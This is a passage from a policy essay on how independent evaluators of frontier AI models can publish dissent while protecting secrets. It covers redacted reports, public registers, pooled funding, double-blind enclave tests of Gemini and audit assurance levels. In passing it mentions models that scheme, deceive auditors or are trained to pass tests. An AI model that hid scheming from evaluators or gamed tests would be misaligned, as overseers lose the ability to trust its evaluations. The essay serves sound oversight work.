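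Morse could publicly name the part he distrusted, explain in general terms why it might fail, and call the weapon "at best unreliable", but he could not publish the classified evidence needed to test his claim. Another senior scientist feared retaliation and would speak to Broad only anonymously. Officials could point to successful detonations in Nevada, but Beckner said he couldn't discuss thickening the weapon's case.

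Beckner acknowledged that the W76 was a candidate for redesign under the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme, which Congress had started funding in late 2004, but he didn't concede that Morse was right. After Congress cancelled the programme, the government continued with a refurbishment it had begun planning around 2000. The National Academies described the refurbished weapon as largely a rebuild of the original nuclear design, so the critics apparently never got the change they wanted. The refurbishment was delayed, but the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* called the country's nuclear weapons functional and reliable.

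The public evidence slightly favours the officials, because the review that found the W76 sound included a team from Livermore, which had an incentive to find flaws in a Los Alamos weapon. But Morse says he was excluded from that review, and outsiders can't check whether it answered his argument. Press coverage made officials defend their conclusion in public but didn't give readers enough information to judge that defence.

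### When governments test AI in secret

Governments that test AI models also see results the public doesn't. They can publish some of them, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its August 2026 incident report. The White House chose secrecy that month for its updated framework for voluntary testing of the most capable models.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to this decision in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026). He argues that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that the framework can't do this if people don't know which companies it covers, who does the testing, what criteria they use or what they find. Critics may suspect favouritism when the government approves a model, and the company's supporters may suspect a political grudge when it rejects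 one, but neither group can check whether its suspicion is right.

There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. As with private evaluators, publishing details could help attackers and lead developers to share less. Keeping the exact questions secret also makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests. Londoño accepts that details useful for a cyberattack should stay classified, but he wants narrow restrictions instead of secrecy about the whole process. He sees no reason to hide the evaluation criteria or the definition of a "covered model".

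The nuclear example supports his point. The directors' letters are secret, but anyone can read the law that specifies who must write them, what questions they must answer, who receives them and when they are due. Outsiders can't tell whether the White House framework requires a tester to report a dangerous result to anyone, or whether an official may rewrite the report first. The White House Accord at least describes where an auditor's findings go, but they go to a committee of the company's own board.

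A law could require the biosecurity group, whatever its NDA said, to tell a named official and a committee of Congress that two novices had completed the laboratory step. The developer could add comments but couldn't block or change the report. The recipe would stay secret, and someone able to delay the launch would know about the danger in time. This would be much better than a contract that lets the developer stop the finding from reaching anyone.

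A secret channel with a duty to report keeps the details confidential and guarantees that someone reads the report, but it fails if that reader ignores the warning. Sending the report to several people helps. If each of four readers had an independent 50% chance of ignoring it, there would be about a 6% chance that all four ignored it. But officials' decisions aren't independent, because officials talk to one another and may rely on the same adviser's opinion that the evaluator is wrong.

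Secrecy also does more harm with AI models than with warheads, because hospitals and software companies have to choose whether to use a new model, and they can't take account of a warning that only officials can read. If the developer launched the model anyway, its customers couldn't tell whether the official had investigated the finding and rejected it for good reasons, or had never read it.

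## Ways to publish dissent without exposing secrets

Most of a developer's customers need to know that a qualified evaluator disagrees, how much it saw, and whether the developer changed the text, but they don't need the secret evidence behind the warning. The most detailed plan for telling them is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026. Some co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan.

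### A short opinion with a confidential annex

An evaluator could split its report into a short public opinion, which the developer can't edit, and a confidential annex with the evidence, so that the whole report isn't blocked over a few secrets. As in financial auditing, the evaluator would choose from a few standard opinions: it agrees with the developer, agrees except on a stated point, disagrees, or couldn't do enough work to tell.

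An evaluator can express dissent in one short sentence that reveals no secrets. In May, METR (2026) rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research by writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

SecureBio already works roughly this way. It follows AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or a shorter statement alongside the developer's report. Developers see the text first and can point out confidential business information, but SecureBio gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models, and it is unclear how this practice fits with the approval right in OpenAI's contract excerpts.

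A standard opinion could easily become formulaic and tell readers little. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out crucial context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access the evaluator had. It proposes a standard form covering the evaluator's identity, scope, methods, access, the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. But AI evaluation still lacks common safety criteria, and a form can't supply them.

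### What Canada tells evaluators to share

Canada has published official guidance that helps to decide what belongs in the public part. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* tells evaluators to be as transparent as they can by default, and at least to publish:

- the purpose of the test and the uses of the model it applies to;
- what they measured and how;
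- the exact model and settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the results;
- any conflicts of interest.

The institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87% may be no better. An evaluator and a developer who report these two scores might not actually disagree.

The guidance lists three things to consider withholding: dangerous data, methods of getting past safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. Evaluators who keep a dataset secret should still describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples. They can share more with trusted bodies such as governments than with the public, and developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

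This list includes neither trade secrets nor facts that would embarrass a developer. But the guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't explain what evaluators should do if their NDA forbids them to publish one of the five basics.

### A second reader for the redactions

An evaluator's redaction statement can tell readers whether a cut affected the conclusions, but not whether the developer had a good reason for it. A second person with permission to read the full text could judge the reason for each cut by asking whether the passage would help an attacker or a competitor, and then publish a ruling. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending disputes over redactions to arbitration until the industry has a standard-setting body to handle them.

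In 2025, METR compared the full and public drafts of Anthropic's risk report. The same check would have been more useful for METR's own November 2026 assessment, because Anthropic chose what to cut and gave the only explanation for the cuts.

The second reader would help little if the developer chose them, or if they hoped to get access to the developer's models later. That probably rules out most rival evaluators, who are also the people best able to understand the material. A second reader could restore what the developer cut, but not what the evaluator left out to protect its relationship with the developer.

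### Public notice and a fixed date

A public register could list each assessment when it starts, with a date for publication, so that outsiders would notice if the evaluator published nothing. It would also record any evaluator's withdrawal, much as listed companies must announce an auditor's departure. The register could name the company and the subject of the assessment without naming the model, which would protect most launch plans.

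*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an oversight body run a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. It also proposes that evaluators "pre-register" their tests, recording the question, the measurements and the standard for success before they see any results. This would stop a developer from arguing afterwards that the evaluator had changed the standard, and stop the evaluator from quietly lowering it.

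A rigid deadline could make reports worse. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, improved greatly after its original deadline. So the register should allow extensions, but publish who asked for each one and why. Otherwise a developer could delay a report indefinitely by answering questions slowly.

### A pool that chooses the evaluator

Paying evaluators from a common fund and having an independent board assign them would protect critics from losing their fees. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for combining this arrangement with repeated measurements. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

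Nobody has yet set up such a pool for AI evaluation, so evaluators make their own funding rules. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, does other assessments without payment, and discloses which arrangement applied.

There are so few AI developers that the usual safeguards are hard to copy. In other industries, auditors often have to avoid getting more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. An AI evaluator with six equal clients and no other income would get about 17% from each. Paying evaluators from a pool funded by the industry would solve this problem, but the board running the pool could still favour the industry.

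### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

An outside test normally puts one side's secrets at risk. If evaluators send their questions to the developer's system, the questions may end up in the training data for its next model. If the developer hands over the model instead, someone might steal it. A "double-blind" evaluation reduces both risks by running the test in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company that owns it can't read the data.

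In August 2026, Google, AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and their partners announced the first double-blind evaluations of a company's proprietary model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how the method works:

1. One party rents an enclave and starts it.
2. The enclave produces a signed digital fingerprint of its software, and both parties check that it matches the software they expected.
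3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own code if those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. After both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever of them they chose beforehand.

The partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model that was already a year old. AVERI used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither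 the questions nor the answers. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the tests. It had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, using an old public model, GPT-2, and a five-row sample of biology questions, neither of which was secret.

The guarantee was weaker than "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects its users if the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so AVERI couldn't check all of it. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits and say AVERI accepted the setup.

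*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the double-blind method at less than 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. The model fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models would need many linked enclaves. The researchers expect the method to matter most for very sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by government bodies.

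The developer must approve the test before it knows the result, which is the method's most useful feature for dissent. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, so the evaluator should be the host. But the method doesn't give the evaluator any right to publish. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how Gemini performed.

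Enclaves might also help outsiders check redacted evidence. For example, a second evaluator could run its own analysis on the data behind METR's November assessment and take away only one agreed number. The Gemini tests did not include such a check.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Readers of a favourable opinion need to know how thorough the evaluation was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very rough.

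| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Ordinary access to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the models' internals, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas it didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
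| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable and said AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic matched AAL-2 in length and in the use of interviews, but METR didn't test the company's unreleased models.

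Under the AVERI plan, the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could write its own summary if the auditor attested that it was fair. This last option is weaker than an opinion the company can't edit, because a fair summary can still make bad news less prominent by leaving it until the end.

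The company could correct factual errors in the draft and respond to it, and the final record would include its objections where appropriate. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an "adverse inference", as financial auditors do. The auditor's conclusion would expire when the model or its safeguards changed significantly.

The paper expects companies to fix some problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for safety, but it could hide how often auditors object, as private settlements do in financial auditing. METR's practice of reviewing both the original and revised versions of a risk report would prevent that.

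### One finding under the combined scheme

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in May and says it gives novices no significant help with a dangerous laboratory step. On 1 March, the pool assigns the biosecurity group to test the claim. The public register lists the company, the subject and a publication date of 30 April. The group pre-registers a trial with 40 novices, half of whom will use the model and half only a search engine. The biosecurity group will disagree with the developer's claim if the novices using the model have at least five more successes than those using only a search engine.

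Nine of the 20 novices with the model succeed, compared with two of the 20 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

The developer reads the draft and asks for three cuts: the name of the step, the number of successes, and a passage about training data that explains the skill. The second reader approves cutting the name because it could help an attacker, and the passage because it reveals a trade secret. The number of successes stays in because it does neither.

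The developer also adds a filter to the model. The group tests the filter in an enclave, using 200 dangerous requests that the developer has never seen. The filter blocks 170 of them, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. On 30 April, the group publishes its disagreement, the results of both tests and the developer's reply.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
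| The group's opinion and both sets of results | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can't edit them |
| The laboratory step and the novices' conversations with the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| The passage about training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| The second reader's decisions | What kind of information was cut, and why | In full | In full |
| The 200 requests | No | On request | No |

The developer could still launch in May, but its customers would know that the filter had missed about one request in seven.

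### Cost, delay, leaks and refusal

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost $6 million, less than a tenth of the commitments METR recorded in six months. Skilled people are scarcer than money. Charnock and colleagues say that deeper access also takes up developers' staff time, and suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators.

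Delay is a more serious objection, because the invented test took two months and a competitor could launch a model in that time. Starting earlier would help. MINT Research describes Apollo's July 2026 proposal that developers let outsiders examine models during training. This wouldn't hold up a release, and it might reveal scheming that later training would hide.

Each additional reader of a confidential annex increases the risk of a leak. Evaluators who work with several companies may also pass on confidential information unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Enclaves can protect a model and a set of questions, but they can't stop an evaluator from disclosing what they remember from an interview.

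None of the remedies works if the developer can refuse it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide when and how deeply to involve outside assessors, and the Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. Evaluators could all insist on the same terms, as the AI Evaluator Forum's members are trying to do, but a developer needs only one credible firm to accept less. Government programmes can have the same weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is starting to test models on blind data, but participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

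Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from January 2028 and publish a summary. People would notice if a summary was missing. But these are compliance audits, so a company might pass even if the auditor thought the company had underestimated a risk.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that governments require an audit before they buy AI for uses such as health care and defence. That would give developers a commercial reason to accept an auditor's terms, but it wouldn't reach a company that sells nothing to governments or keeps its most dangerous models for internal use.
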